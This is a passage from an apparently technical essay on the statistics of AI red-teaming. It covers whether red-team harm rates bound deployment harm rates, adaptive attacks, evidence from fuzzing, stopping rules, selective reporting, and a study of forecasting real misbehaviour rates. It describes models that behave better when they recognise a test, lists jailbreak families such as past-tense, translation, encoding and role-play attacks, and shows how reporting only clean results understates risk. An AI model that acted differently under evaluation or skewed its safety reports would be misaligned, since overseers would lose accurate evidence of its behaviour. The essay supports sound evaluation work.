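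The rest of the posterior is not protected in this way. A regulator who cited the lower limit of 1.9% as proof of a minimum harm rate in deployment would be wrong by a factor of 32. The posterior mean and any prediction of the number of incidents are no more reliable.

A large enough gap between the test and deployment rates also makes the choice between the Jeffreys and exact bounds less important. After 20 clean trials, the Jeffreys bound is 9.1%. That is too low if the test rate is slightly higher, but it still covers any deployment rate below 9.1%.

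The condition concerns the two averages, so it can hold even if the testers miss some requests. Suppose the team that overlooked 0.5% of traffic had used attacks that succeed 5% of the time. The missed requests would still add 0.1% to the deployment rate, but the upper bound would normally be above 5%, so nobody would be misled about how high the rate could be. Missed requests are dangerous when the test rate is very low, which is also when the developer is most likely to release the model.

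### When tests cover everything users do

An evaluator who can't be sure that the tests are harder may be able to limit how badly they undersample any input. Suppose that D(x) is at most M times Q(x) for every x. Then

θ(D) = Σ D(x) h(x) ≤ M Σ Q(x) h(x) = M θ(Q)

so M times an upper bound on the test rate is an upper bound on the deployment rate. M can't be less than 1, and it equals 1 only when Q and D are identical.

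With M = 20, this protection requires many more trials. A clean test of 299 trials gives an exact bound of 1% on the test rate and therefore 20% on the deployment rate. Lowering the deployment bound to 1% requires a test bound of 0.05%, which takes 5,990 clean trials. After 20 clean trials, the scaled bound is 278%, which is uninformative because a rate cannot exceed 100%.

Even M = 20 is a strong assumption. It requires every kind of input, however unusual, to have a share of the test at least one-twentieth of its share of the traffic. If the test omits any kind of request that occurs in the traffic, M is infinite. But if a team draws half its prompts at random from actual traffic, M is at most 2, however it chooses the other half.

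According to *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024), researchers commonly bound this ratio from above and below when studying how sensitive a result is to its assumptions. The lower bound gives a minimum harm rate, because if D(x) is at least m times Q(x) everywhere, then θ(D) is at least m × θ(Q). In the example with hazardous requests, m is 0.01, because these requests make up 1% of traffic and all of the test. The misleading lower limit of 1.9% then becomes a valid one of 0.019%.

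Nuclear engineers have a version of this problem with far fewer kinds of input. A reactor's protection system must shut down the reactor when any of several kinds of incident occurs. The computer-based system at Sizewell B, a British power station, went through 5,000 simulated incidents to support a claim that it would fail in at most one incident in 1,000. For such claims, the safety standard IEC 61508 assumes that the tests have the same distribution as incidents in operation. Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, work out what an engineer can claim when the two distributions differ.

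Their argument extends the rule of three. If every test is clean, then with 95% confidence the failure rates can't be so high that one would have expected more than 3.0 failures in total. In the worst case, all 3.0 belong to the class of incident with the fewest tests relative to its share of real use. The upper bound is therefore

3.0 × the largest value of pᵢ/nᵢ

where pᵢ is a class's share of real use and nᵢ is the number of tests it received.

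In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, 3,000 clean tests cover five classes, and the rarest class gets only six. If real incidents have the same distribution, the bound is 0.1%. But if the rarest class makes up 10.2% of incidents instead of 0.2%, M is 51 and the bound rises to 5.1%, as if only 59 of the 3,000 tests had counted. (The formula is slightly too cautious here, and an exact calculation gives 4.0%.) They show that relatively few extra tests can fix this. With 300 more clean tests of the rarest class, the worst case is 0.22%. With 300 more of every class, the bound stays at 0.1% as long as no class's share rises by more than ten percentage points.

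A developer who knows very little about future traffic can use the same formula. Suppose red-teamers divide all possible requests into 50 categories, and the developer is sure only that no category will exceed 10% of traffic. A bound of 0.1% on the harm rate then requires about 300 clean trials in each category, or 15,000 in total, compared with 2,995 for a representative sample.

There is no complete list of possible incidents for a language model. A simulated pressure drop closely resembles a real one, but a red team's fraud prompts may be quite unlike those that fraudsters write. D(x)/Q(x) can then be very large for some prompts within a category, even when the category as a whole has plenty of tests. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that existing AI test cases often don't follow the distribution of real use, and proposes reweighting the results by class.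 This too relies on the tests being representative within each class.

### Why a clean test alone gives no upper bound

Kaur's warning that a clean test alone puts no upper limit on the deployment rate applies when the evaluator can't assume either that the tests are harder or that M is finite. The proof is short. Suppose the model causes harm on every input in some region A and on no other input. The test rate is then Q(A), the share of test prompts that fall in A, and the deployment rate is D(A). Nothing stops Q(A) from being very close to 0 while D(A) is very close to 1. The chance of a clean test is

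(1 − Q(A))ⁿ

For any fixed number of trials n, this approaches 1 as Q(A) approaches 0. The results would then look just like those of a harmless model, even though almost every real interaction would cause harm.

So no formula can solve the problem without an assumption about Q and D. A method that made none and still had 95% coverage of the deployment rate would have to work for Kaur's model too, so its upper bound after a clean test would have to be 100%, even after a million trials. Nobody would expect a real model to be this bad, but that expectation comes from what we know about models and their users, and we could rule out such a model on the same grounds without running the test.

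Bayesian estimates also depend on what is assumed about untested inputs. An evaluator who knows that 0.5% of traffic went untested could give its harm rate a separate Jeffreys prior, independent of the rate elsewhere. Clean trials on other inputs leave that prior unchanged, with a mean of 50%, so the expected deployment harm rate never falls below 0.25%. The usual calculation uses a Jeffreys prior for a single overall rate, and clean tests can push that estimate towards zero only because the calculation assumes that untested requests have the same harm rate as tested ones.

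If we know what share of traffic is untested, we can still put an upper bound on the deployment rate by assuming that every request in that share leads to harm. The upper bound is then the bound for the tested part plus the untested share. In the example, after 10,000 clean trials, this gives 0.019% + 0.5%, or about 0.52%, which is above the true rate of 0.11%. More trials on the tested part can lower only the 0.019%.

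### Whether hard prompts make red teaming conservative

An upper bound on θ(Q) is safe to use for deployment if θ(Q) is at least θ(D), meaning that test prompts cause harm at least as often, on average, as deployment inputs do. People often argue that this must be true because red-team prompts are harder than anything ordinary users send. It has to be true for the system the developer releases, and the model must respond to a test prompt as it would if a user had sent it.

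The claim is plausible for the first test of a new model. In the example with hazardous requests, test prompts lead to harm 83 times as often as ordinary use does. But developers then fix what the testers found. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one such case with OpenAI's latest flagship model. An early variant, with the separate safety classifiers switched off, rarely refused the requests in a screening-evasion benchmark. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. Variants with full production safeguards had refused the requests throughout.

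The updated variant is presumably safer, but its perfect score could mean that it refuses all requests of this type or only those similar to the benchmark's. Suppose that, in the example with hazardous requests, the developer trains the model until it never fails on the 100 red-team prompts, and that this also prevents half the harm from other hazardous requests. The deployment harm rate falls from 0.06% to about 0.035%. The rate on the old prompts falls from 5% to zero, so they now elicit harm less often than deployment requests do. If the developer reran each prompt 100 times and treated the results as 10,000 independent trials, the Jeffreys bound would be 0.019%, about half the true deployment rate.

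Developers routinely make such fixes. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company improved GPT-5.6's safeguards against universal jailbreaks it had found through intensive automated red-teaming. As a result of such fixes, test sets become less informative. The GPT-5 system card reports that OpenAI's recent models were close to perfect on its standard set of disallowed requests, so the set no longer gave a useful signal and OpenAI built a harder one to replace it.

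Replacing old prompts with recent failures helps, but those failures came from an earlier model. Williams and colleagues explain that OpenAI's Challenging Prompts evaluations consist of production prompts on which models have previously misbehaved. OpenAI reports in *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that the model responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests from production and human red-teamers. This is good evidence of progress on known problems, but a new model may fail on different requests, especially if it can do things its predecessor couldn't.

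Users also change their behaviour. A newly published jailbreak that works half the time would add 0.1 percentage points to the deployment harm rate if it made up only 0.2% of traffic, and a test set built before its publication may contain nothing like it. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more during one model's deployment than they changed when a new model was introduced, though they caution that system prompt updates could be partly responsible.

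All of these arguments assume that h(x) is the same in testing and in use, so a model that recognizes tests undermines them. If the model behaves better when it detects a test, the measured rate can be too low even when the prompts are drawn at random from real traffic. Suppose it recognizes 90% of test prompts, regardless of how dangerous they are, and never causes harm on those. The measured rate is then a tenth of what the same prompts would produce in deployment. An upper bound would be safe only if the test prompts were at least ten times as harmful as ordinary use. In a September 2026 update to the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI tells readers to consider its findings on evaluation awareness when interpreting a lack of observed failures.

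Evaluators can check part of the claim that red teaming is conservative. Kaur recommends that they report the attack success rate on held-out families of attacks, which the developer didn't use when building the safeguards. If these attacks succeed much more often than familiar ones, the safeguards are narrow, and a clean result on the familiar attacks is probably too optimistic. Checking whether even the held-out attacks resemble what real attackers send is harder because, as far as Kaur knows, there is no large public collection of real attack traffic. She thinks building such a collection is more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

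## Adaptive search, stopping rules and selective reporting

The calculations so far assume that testers choose their source of prompts before seeing any results, but red-teamers seldom work that way. They change an attack when it fails, stop when they think they have seen enough, report the attacks that worked best, and rerun old prompts after the developer has fixed the model. Each habit lets earlier results influence the data, so an evaluator who puts k and n into the usual formula can be badly wrong even about the test rate.

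### When each prompt depends on the last

Suppose a tester sends 100 probes to a model. Each probe has a 1% chance of producing harm until one succeeds. The tester then sends variants of the successful prompt, and half of those work. Campaigns average 19 harmful outputs, but few come close to that number. In 37% of them no probe succeeds, and the one-sided 95% Jeffreys upper bound on the harm rate is 1.9%. The rest average 30 harmful outputs, and a count of 30 gives a 95% Jeffreys interval from 22% to 39%. Two testers could use the same method on the same model and publish results that seem to contradict each other.

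The binomial formula fails here because there is no single rate to estimate. Let θₜ be the probability that probe t produces harm, given everything that happened before it. In the example, θₜ is 1% before the first success and 50% afterwards. The share of harmful outputs estimates the average of θₜ over one campaign, and that average depends on how early the first success comes.

This is why Kaur counts a whole campaign of linked probes as one trial. After one unsuccessful campaign, the 95% upper bound on the chance that another campaign would succeed is 77% with the Jeffreys prior and 95% with the exact method. If the evaluator treated the 100 probes as independent trials, the same methods would give upper bounds of 1.9% and 2.95%, supposedly on the success rate per probe. Kaur considers this miscount the most likely way for evaluators to misuse her method in their own favour.

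One campaign can still be strong evidence. Suppose a skilled team would break a dangerous model in 90% of its campaigns and an acceptable one in 10%. An unsuccessful campaign then lowers the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of 9. If a dangerous model failed on 0.1% of a fixed set of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure to lower the odds as much. But if the team also broke acceptable models 85% of the time, even five unsuccessful campaigns would lower the odds by a factor of only 7.6. An attack's value as a test therefore depends on how much more often it works on dangerous models than on acceptable ones, not just on its success rate.

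To measure the 90%, an evaluator can run the whole procedure on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them. The measured figure will be too high if the model under test recognizes evaluations and the reference model does not.

When a tester's search improves with each probe, the Jeffreys calculation underestimates the chance that later probes will succeed. Suppose the tester learns from each refusal, so that the chance of success rises steadily from 0.03% on the first probe to 3% on the hundredth. There is a 22% chance that all 100 probes fail. If they do, the Jeffreys upper bound is 1.9%, which is above the average success rate so far (1.5%) but below the next probe's 3.03% chance of success. The Jeffreys posterior gives a 29% chance of at least one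 success in the next 100 probes, but the true chance is 99% if the tester keeps improving at the same pace.

### Evidence from software fuzzing

Software engineers have measured this effect on a much larger scale. A fuzzer is a program that looks for bugs in other software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. A blackbox fuzzer makes random changes to a fixed set of starting inputs, called seeds. A greybox fuzzer also tracks which code each input reaches and adds any input that reaches new code to its seeds. Blackbox inputs therefore all come from one distribution, while the greybox distribution changes with every new seed.

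In this field, residual risk means the probability that the next input triggers a bug when the campaign so far has found none. Böhme's framework, *STADS* (2018), borrows its estimators from ecologists, who use the species they have seen to estimate how many they have missed. The best known is the Good–Turing estimator:

chance that the next input reaches something new ≈ (number of things seen exactly once)/(number of inputs)

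If a campaign has reached many parts of the code only once, there are probably many more that it hasn't reached at all. Triggering a bug for the first time also counts as reaching something new, so the chance of reaching something new is an upper limit on the residual risk.

*STADS* reported good results in a preliminary study even for AFL, a greybox fuzzer. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), however, warned that adaptive test generation biases the estimates and suggested looking to ecology for corrections. Ecologists who search more intensively wherever they find a rare species can use the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which gives less weight to observations that the search made more likely.

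Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing systematically and substantially understated the risk in greybox campaigns. An engineer who stopped when the estimated risk reached an acceptable level might have needed a campaign orders of magnitude longer for the actual risk to reach that level.

Adaptive bias arises in fuzzing because the estimators average over the whole campaign, including the early period when the fuzzer had few useful seeds, while the next input comes from the improved set of seeds. *Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing* (Liyanage, 2021) illustrates this with a simulation in which the probability of hitting a particular bug rises as the fuzzer collects seeds.

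Correcting the bias has proved hard. The 2021 study proposed two kinds of estimator. A "reset" estimator counts only what the fuzzer has seen exactly once since it last added a seed, or since one of the last few additions. A "mean local" estimator keeps a separate tally for each seed and combines them. According to Liyanage, the mean local version of Good–Turing almost never understated the chance of reaching something new.

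Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, tested both estimators on eight real programs, running 20 greybox campaigns of 24 hours on each. The reset estimator was too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program, about 2,600 on average, and nearly 200,000 on a library for capturing network traffic. The mean local estimator was too high by a factor of about 70 on average, partly because it gives a high estimate to every seed that the fuzzer has not yet tried. An engineer who relied on it would waste computing time, which is much less serious than stopping too early.

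Lee and Böhme reduced the second error by counting the inputs that reached code elements seen only once, instead of the elements themselves. Code elements tend to appear together, as related prompts tend to fail together, so one unusual input can add hundreds of elements seen only once. After an hour of one blackbox campaign on a font library, the fuzzer had reached 200 elements exactly once, in 57 separate runs. In the next batch of the same number of runs, 61 reached something new, so 57 was a good forecast and 200 was far too high. In greybox campaigns, the same change lowered the average overestimate from a factor of about 70 to about 33.

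Most of the new code that testing reaches is harmless, so even a perfect forecast of reaching new code would be of little use for predicting bugs. In Lee and Böhme's blackbox tests on four programs with known bugs, their improved estimates were still roughly 40 to 350 times the actual chance of finding a bug.

In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (2024) divide a greybox campaign into short stretches, during which the distribution changes little, and shuffle the inputs within each. The shuffled data resemble a blackbox campaign, so the standard estimators apply. They then fit a trend to the estimates and extrapolate it. On four of five programs, this reduced the error in predicting how quickly a fuzzer would reach new code by at least a factor of ten, compared with a standard method from ecology. Longer stretches give more data for each estimate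 but also contain more adaptive bias.

Running a fuzzer for longer might also reduce adaptive bias, if the fuzzer eventually stops getting useful feedback. The 2021 analysis predicts that this bias shrinks over time, and later researchers suggested that it becomes negligible once the number of code elements seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. In February 2026, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues published *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, a plan to test this by comparing greybox and blackbox campaigns. They note that the bias could also level off or increase again.

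The sizes of these errors don't apply to red teaming, because a fuzzer can run a billion inputs and record what each one reached, while a red team may send a few hundred prompts and has no comparable measure of progress. But the cause of the errors is the same. A red team that learns from its refusals is more likely to elicit harm at the end of a campaign than its average result suggests, and so is an attacker who starts from what the red team published.

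### When testing stops

The number of trials can depend on the results even if every prompt comes from the same distribution. Suppose one team plans 20 trials and sees a single harmful output, on the last trial, while another plans to test until the first harmful output and gets it on trial 20. Both teams have seen 19 harmless outputs followed by a harmful one, but Jeffreys's rule gives them different estimates.

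The difference comes from the Fisher information. If N is the number of trials the plan will produce, which may be random, then

I(θ) = E[N]/(θ(1 − θ))

where E[N] is the expected number of trials when the harm rate is θ. *Objective Bayesian analysis under sequential experimentation* (2008) gives this result for stopping rules in general. For a fixed n, E[N] is a constant and drops out, which leaves the usual Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior. A team that waits for the first harmful output needs 1/θ trials on average, so its prior gains a factor of √(1/θ):

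π(θ) ∝ θ^(−1) (1 − θ)^(−1/2)

Multiplying each prior by θ(1 − θ)¹⁹ gives the two posteriors.

| Plan | Posterior | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after 20 trials | Beta(1.5, 19.5) | 7.1% | 0.5% to 21.1% |
| Stop at the first harmful output | Beta(1, 19.5) | 4.9% | 0.1% to 17.2% |

The second prior favours low rates more strongly because the plan produces more data when the rate is low. It is also improper (its density integrates to infinity), although the posterior is proper once a harmful output has occurred. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) gives another example, a plan that stops after three successes in a row. This plan can run for a very long time when the rate is low, and its Jeffreys prior is roughly proportional to 1/θ² near zero.

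Many statisticians think the stopping plan should make no difference. It would be odd for a developer's estimate to change because the team had privately intended to stop sooner. The likelihood principle holds that the data affect conclusions about θ only through the likelihood, the probability of the observed data as a function of θ. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives the example of three successes in 12 trials, where the likelihoods for a fixed number of trials and a fixed number of successes differ only by a constant factor. In the red-team example, the likelihoods are 20θ(1 − θ)¹⁹ and θ(1 − θ)¹⁹. The first has the factor of 20 only because it counts every trial in which the one harmful output could have occurred. *Robust Bayesianism and Likelihoodism* (2020) shows that the likelihoods for a particular sequence of results are identical, as long as the decision to stop depends only on the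 results.

*Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) quotes the statistician L. J. Savage on the idea that the stopping rule should not affect what we infer from the data. He thought it a scandal when he first heard it in 1952, but later could "scarcely believe that some people resist an idea so patently right". The lectures add that Bayesians get the same answer under different stopping rules unless their prior depends on the rule, as the Jeffreys prior does.

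Objective Bayesians, who choose priors by formal rules, can reply that they value the Jeffreys prior mainly for its coverage, meaning how often its intervals would contain the true rate if the team repeated its plan. If harm is rare and the team always stops at the first harmful output, 95% intervals from the fixed-n prior contain the true rate only 89% of the time, mostly because an early harmful output produces an interval whose lower end is above the true rate. The prior for the team's actual plan gives 95% coverage. So an evaluator can't have both good coverage and estimates that ignore the plan.

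For clean tests, however, following Jeffreys's rule makes the bound less reliable. A realistic team would stop at the first harmful output or after n trials, whichever came first, so the expected number of trials is (1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ)/θ. In a large test, the prior computed for this plan lowers the 95% bound after n clean trials from 1.92/n to about 1.6/n, and coverage at harm rates just above the bound falls from 85% to about 80%. The exact bound is 3.0/n whether the team uses this plan or always runs n trials, because the probability of a clean test is (1 − θ)ⁿ in both cases.

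The exact bound can fail under some stopping rules. Suppose a developer keeps testing until the exact 95% upper bound on the harm rate is at most 5%. That happens after 59 trials with no harmful outputs, 93 with one, 124 with two or 153 with three. If the developer chooses one of these points in advance and checks only there, a model with a true rate just above 5% has slightly less than a 5% chance of passing. If the developer checks at all four and stops at the first pass, the chance is nearly 11%, and it keeps growing with further checks.

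A Bayesian posterior with a fixed prior needs no adjustment for these checks. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) proves a similar result for posterior odds, which don't depend on the stopping rule. But the corresponding guarantee about error rates is an average over models whose harm rates follow the prior. It doesn't show how often this developer would release this model if its rate were just above 5%.

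Even under the likelihood principle, the reason for stopping can matter. *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) describes stopping rules as informative when they depend on the unknown rate other than through the data. If a manager ends a clean test early because another team has just found a serious jailbreak, the decision to stop is evidence about the model that the 12 or 15 clean trials in the report don't include.

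### Reporting one attack out of several

Suppose a red team tries ten families of attack, such as role play, translation and encoded text, with 20 independent trials of each. Every family has a true success rate of 10%. If the team chose one family in advance, its one-sided 95% Jeffreys upper bound would be too low only after a clean test, where it is 9.1%. The chance of that is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. But the chance that at least one of the ten families has a clean test is

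1 − (1 − 0.9²⁰)¹⁰ ≈ 73%

A developer who wants to reassure people can therefore usually find a family with no harmful outputs and publish a bound that is too low. A researcher promoting a new attack will instead publish the family with the most harmful outputs.

| Family reported | Average observed rate | Upper bound below 10% | Lower bound above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen in advance | 10% | 12% of the time | 4% |
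| Fewest harmful outputs of ten | 1.4% | 73% | almost never |
| Most harmful outputs of ten | 21% | almost never | 36% |

The lower bounds in the table are also one-sided 95% Jeffreys bounds. Readers can't tell from a published count of 0 in 20 or 5 in 20 which row of the table applies. If the team had tried 20 families instead of 10, the chance of at least one clean test would have been 93%.

The exact method does better here only because its bound for 20 clean trials is 13.9%, which is above the true rate. If every family had a true rate of 14%, the exact bound would be too low 5% of the time for a family chosen in advance and 39% of the time for the family with the best result out of ten. To keep the total chance of error across the ten families below 5%, the team could use a 99.5% bound for each. This would raise the exact bound after a clean test from 13.9% to 23.3%. Whether a Bayesian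 needs a similar correction depends on the prior.

A correction requires the number of attacks that the team tried, including the ones it abandoned. It must also account for less obvious forms of selection, such as trying several graders, system prompts or model snapshots and reporting only one, or merging harm categories after seeing which ones look bad. Repeating a whole test has the same effect. If a model fails 10% of the time, a developer who keeps repeating a 20-trial test can expect a run with no failures after about eight attempts. Kaur recommends that laboratories register their harm categories, sampling strategy and decision criteria in advance, which would at least let outsiders see when a report leaves something out.

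### Fixing failures and running the same prompts again

Developers often check a fix by rerunning the prompts that caused harm. In the earlier example of a retrained model, the old prompts stopped causing harm, but half the harm from other hazardous requests remained. In other cases, much more than half can remain.

Suppose a model has 1,000 separate weaknesses that each affect 0.004% of the test distribution, for a total harm rate of 4%. A test of 200 random prompts produces eight harmful outputs, each from a different weakness, and the developer fixes those eight weaknesses. The harm rate falls from 4% to 3.97%. When the team reruns the same 200 prompts, every output is harmless. The Jeffreys formula would then give an upper bound of about 1.0%, a quarter of the true rate.

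The first test gives better information about what remains. The Good–Turing estimator works for weaknesses as well as for code, provided that the prompts are a random sample. The team saw eight weaknesses once each in 200 trials, so the estimated chance that another random prompt hits an unseen weakness is 8/200, or 4%. If the eight harmful outputs had come from two weaknesses, four from each, the estimate would be zero. That is too low to take literally after 200 trials, but it would be a good sign that the two repairs had removed most of the problem. Deciding which outputs share a weakness takes judgement, and can change the estimate considerably.

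Suppose a broad fix lowers the success rate of one kind of attack from 10% to 1%, while a narrow fix stops only the prompts in the test and leaves the rate at about 10%. Rerunning those prompts would give a clean result with either fix, so it can't change the odds between them. With 20 new prompts of the same kind, the chance of a clean result is 82% for the broad fix and 12% for the narrow one, so a clean result would raise the odds of a broad fix by a factor of 6.7.

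Kaur similarly distinguishes behavioural safety, in which a model refuses particular formulations, from structural safety, in which it avoids the harm however someone asks for it. She cites published attacks that get past refusals by putting a request in the past tense, translating it, encoding it or framing it as role play. If a developer has trained on the original wording, these variants are a better test than the original prompts.

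Testing each fix on new prompts brings back the stopping problem if the developer repeats the cycle until a test is clean. Suppose none of the fixes helps and the model still fails 10% of the time. Each new test of 20 prompts has a 12% chance of being clean, so over five rounds the developer has a 48% chance of getting at least one clean test and mistaking it for a successful fix. An evaluator who sees only the last round cannot tell whether the model improved or the test was clean by chance.

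### Bounds that hold whenever testing stops

A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval after every trial, and with 95% probability all of these intervals contain the true value. The evaluator can therefore stop at any time, for any reason, and use the latest interval. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has its stated coverage only at a single sample size fixed in advance.

The method also allows the success rate θₜ to change from trial to trial. To construct an upper bound, the evaluator first chooses a number w between 0 and 1 and starts a score at 1. After each trial, the evaluator multiplies the score by w if the output was harmful and by 1 if it was not, then divides it by 1 − (1 − w)θₜ. This divisor is the expected value of the multiplier, so on average the score neither rises nor falls, whatever happened earlier. Such a process is called a martingale. By Ville's inequality, a martingale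 that starts at 1 and never becomes negative has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

If the score stays below 20, some algebra gives an upper bound on the average of θ₁ to θₙ after k harmful outputs:

average of θₜ < [1 − (0.05 × wᵏ)^(1/n)]/(1 − w)

With at least 95% probability, this holds for every n. With w = 1/2, the bound after 300 trials is 2.0% if there are no harmful outputs and 3.4% if there are three. The exact bounds for a test fixed at 300 trials are 1.0% and 2.6%, so allowing the test to stop at any time raises the bound considerably. More elaborate versions combine many values of w and raise it less.

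If w is zero, the formula gives a bound only while no harmful output has appeared, and it is the ordinary exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). A team that makes no claim after seeing a harmful output can therefore adapt each prompt to earlier results, stop at any time and still use the exact bound. By the same argument, the Jeffreys bound of 1.92/n has a guaranteed confidence level of only about 85%.

In all these cases the bound applies to the average conditional rate, which is the chance of harm on each trial given the earlier results, averaged over the trials the team actually ran. In the earlier example of a tester who improves with each refusal, the exact bound of 2.95% after 100 clean probes is above the average rate of 1.5% but below the next probe's 3.03% chance of success. The average can also differ widely between campaigns against the same model. For the tester whose probes work 1% of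 the time before the first success and 50% afterwards, the average is 1% if no probe succeeds and about 40% if the twentieth probe is the first to succeed.

A campaign of 100 probes provides 100 observations for estimating how often that campaign's own prompts caused harm, but only one for estimating how often such campaigns succeed. Neither rate is necessarily close to the deployment rate.

Repairs and selective reporting still need separate treatment. If a model shows a 10% harm rate over 100 trials, and then a 1% rate over 100 more after the developer repairs it, the average is 5.5%, which describes neither version. The evaluator should therefore start a new sequence after each repair. A team that runs ten confidence sequences and publishes only the most favourable one can still exceed the 5% error allowance, unless it divides that allowance among all ten.

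## What measured deployment rates show

Once a model is in use, its developer can measure how often real conversations lead to harm and compare that rate with the one estimated from tests. Williams and colleagues did this for OpenAI's GPT-5 series, comparing two sets of forecasts. One set was based on prompts chosen because earlier models had failed on them, and the other was based on ordinary past conversations.

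### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The second method, which they call deployment simulation, starts from recent ChatGPT traffic. They pick user messages uniformly at random and cut off each conversation after the chosen message. The new model writes the next reply, and a grader (GPT-5 Thinking) flags the reply if it shows a given misbehaviour. The share of flagged replies is the forecast. After release, the same grader labels a sample of the model's real replies.

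The study uses about 1.3 million conversations from four models, dated August 2025 to March 2026. It excludes business accounts, coding agents, software that calls the models directly, conversations with attached files, and users who have not agreed to let OpenAI use their data. Its deployment distribution therefore covers only part of ChatGPT use.

The grader looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are types of disallowed content, such as harassment, extremism and unsafe help with self-harm. The other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as inventing tool results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. None is specifically about biological weapons or cyberattacks.

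The forecasts had two rivals. One simply assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The other used OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, the adversarially selected test set, which covers nine of the disallowed-content categories. Failure rates on these prompts are far too high to serve as forecasts directly, so Williams and colleagues converted them with a formula fitted separately to each category:

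log q = α log x + β

Here x is a model's failure rate on the adversarial prompts, q is its deployment rate, and α and β come from the three earlier models.

The main test was GPT-5.4. The team registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but the day before they first looked at the outcomes. The outcomes came from about 700,000 conversations in the second and third weeks of use.

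To turn counts into rates, Williams and colleagues used the Jeffreys posterior mean, which is (K + ½)/(N + 1) for K flagged replies out of N. They mostly measured errors as ratios, and a raw rate of zero would make a ratio infinite. With no flags in 200,000 replies, the formula gives 0.25 per 100,000. The preregistered tests scored these smoothed forecasts against the raw, unsmoothed outcome counts. The score for a forecast p is

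−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]

divided by N, and lower is better. A forecast of exactly zero would get an infinite penalty as soon as the misbehaviour occurred once.

### How well adversarial prompts predicted deployment

The table shows the results for GPT-5.4 in the nine categories with adversarial prompts. The last three columns give rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Failures on adversarial prompts | Forecast from those prompts | Forecast from simulation | Measured after release |
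|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 12.1 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 53.9 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 6.6 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 23.7 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

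In the seven categories where the adversarial prompts caused any failures, the failure rate on those prompts was between 61 and about 1,230 times the deployment rate. An evaluator therefore can't estimate the deployment rate by dividing the adversarial rate by a standard number. For violent wrongdoing, the fitted line slopes downwards because, among the three earlier models, those that failed more often on the adversarial prompts tended to fail less often in deployment.

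The two tests with perfect scores were the most misleading. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 passed every adversarial prompt about non-violent wrongdoing, up from 92.3% for GPT-5.2. The formula's forecast for GPT-5.4 was 0.7 per 100,000, but the measured rate was 11.4, only slightly below GPT-5.2's 13.2. On extremism, all four models had perfect scores, while their deployment rates were 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 per 100,000. Without any observed failures, the extremism forecast depended entirely on the half-failures the Jeffreys formula added.

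Simulation had the better score in 6 of the 9 categories. Williams and colleagues used a sign-flip test to judge the average difference. If neither method were better, each category's difference would be equally likely to favour either one, so all 512 patterns of signs would be equally likely. In 24 of them, simulation's average advantage is at least as large as the one observed, so p = 0.047. Almost all of simulation's advantage came from sexual content and the two categories with clean adversarial tests.

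That p-value was 0.13 for the March forecasts and 0.006 for the revised ones. After seeing the outcomes, the team found and corrected a mistake that had made the adversarial forecasts look worse than they were, which raised the p-value to 0.047. They say the final result should not count as confirmatory. They published all three versions, so readers can see how much the conclusion depended on the team's choices.

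A developer may care more about whether a problem will grow or shrink. Over three successive releases, the nine categories give 27 changes, of which 13 were by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13 (92%) and the adversarial prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the adversarial prompts' six misses were in extremism, where their score stayed at zero. Without those three cases, simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the adversarial prompts in 7 of 10. Over all 27 changes, simulation was right in 20 and the adversarial prompts in 16.

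### The previous model's rate was hard to beat

Simulation compared much less favorably with the assumption that nothing would change. It scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

Many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so the old rates were good forecasts. Across all 20 categories and three releases, simulated and measured rates have a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation is high partly because some misbehaviours are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation with measured rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the previous model's rates.

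Simulation had a smaller error than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favours simulation, because the previous rate is by definition wrong by at least that factor in all 11. The developer also can't know before release which categories will change that much. Still, simulation can sometimes predict a change, which is impossible using the previous rate alone. For lying about tools, it predicted a rise from 65 to 198 per 100,000, and the measured rate was 207.

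The typical forecast was fairly close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, though the largest errors can be roughly ten times that. One of these large errors was in the GPT-5.4 results.

### An error that more trials would not reveal

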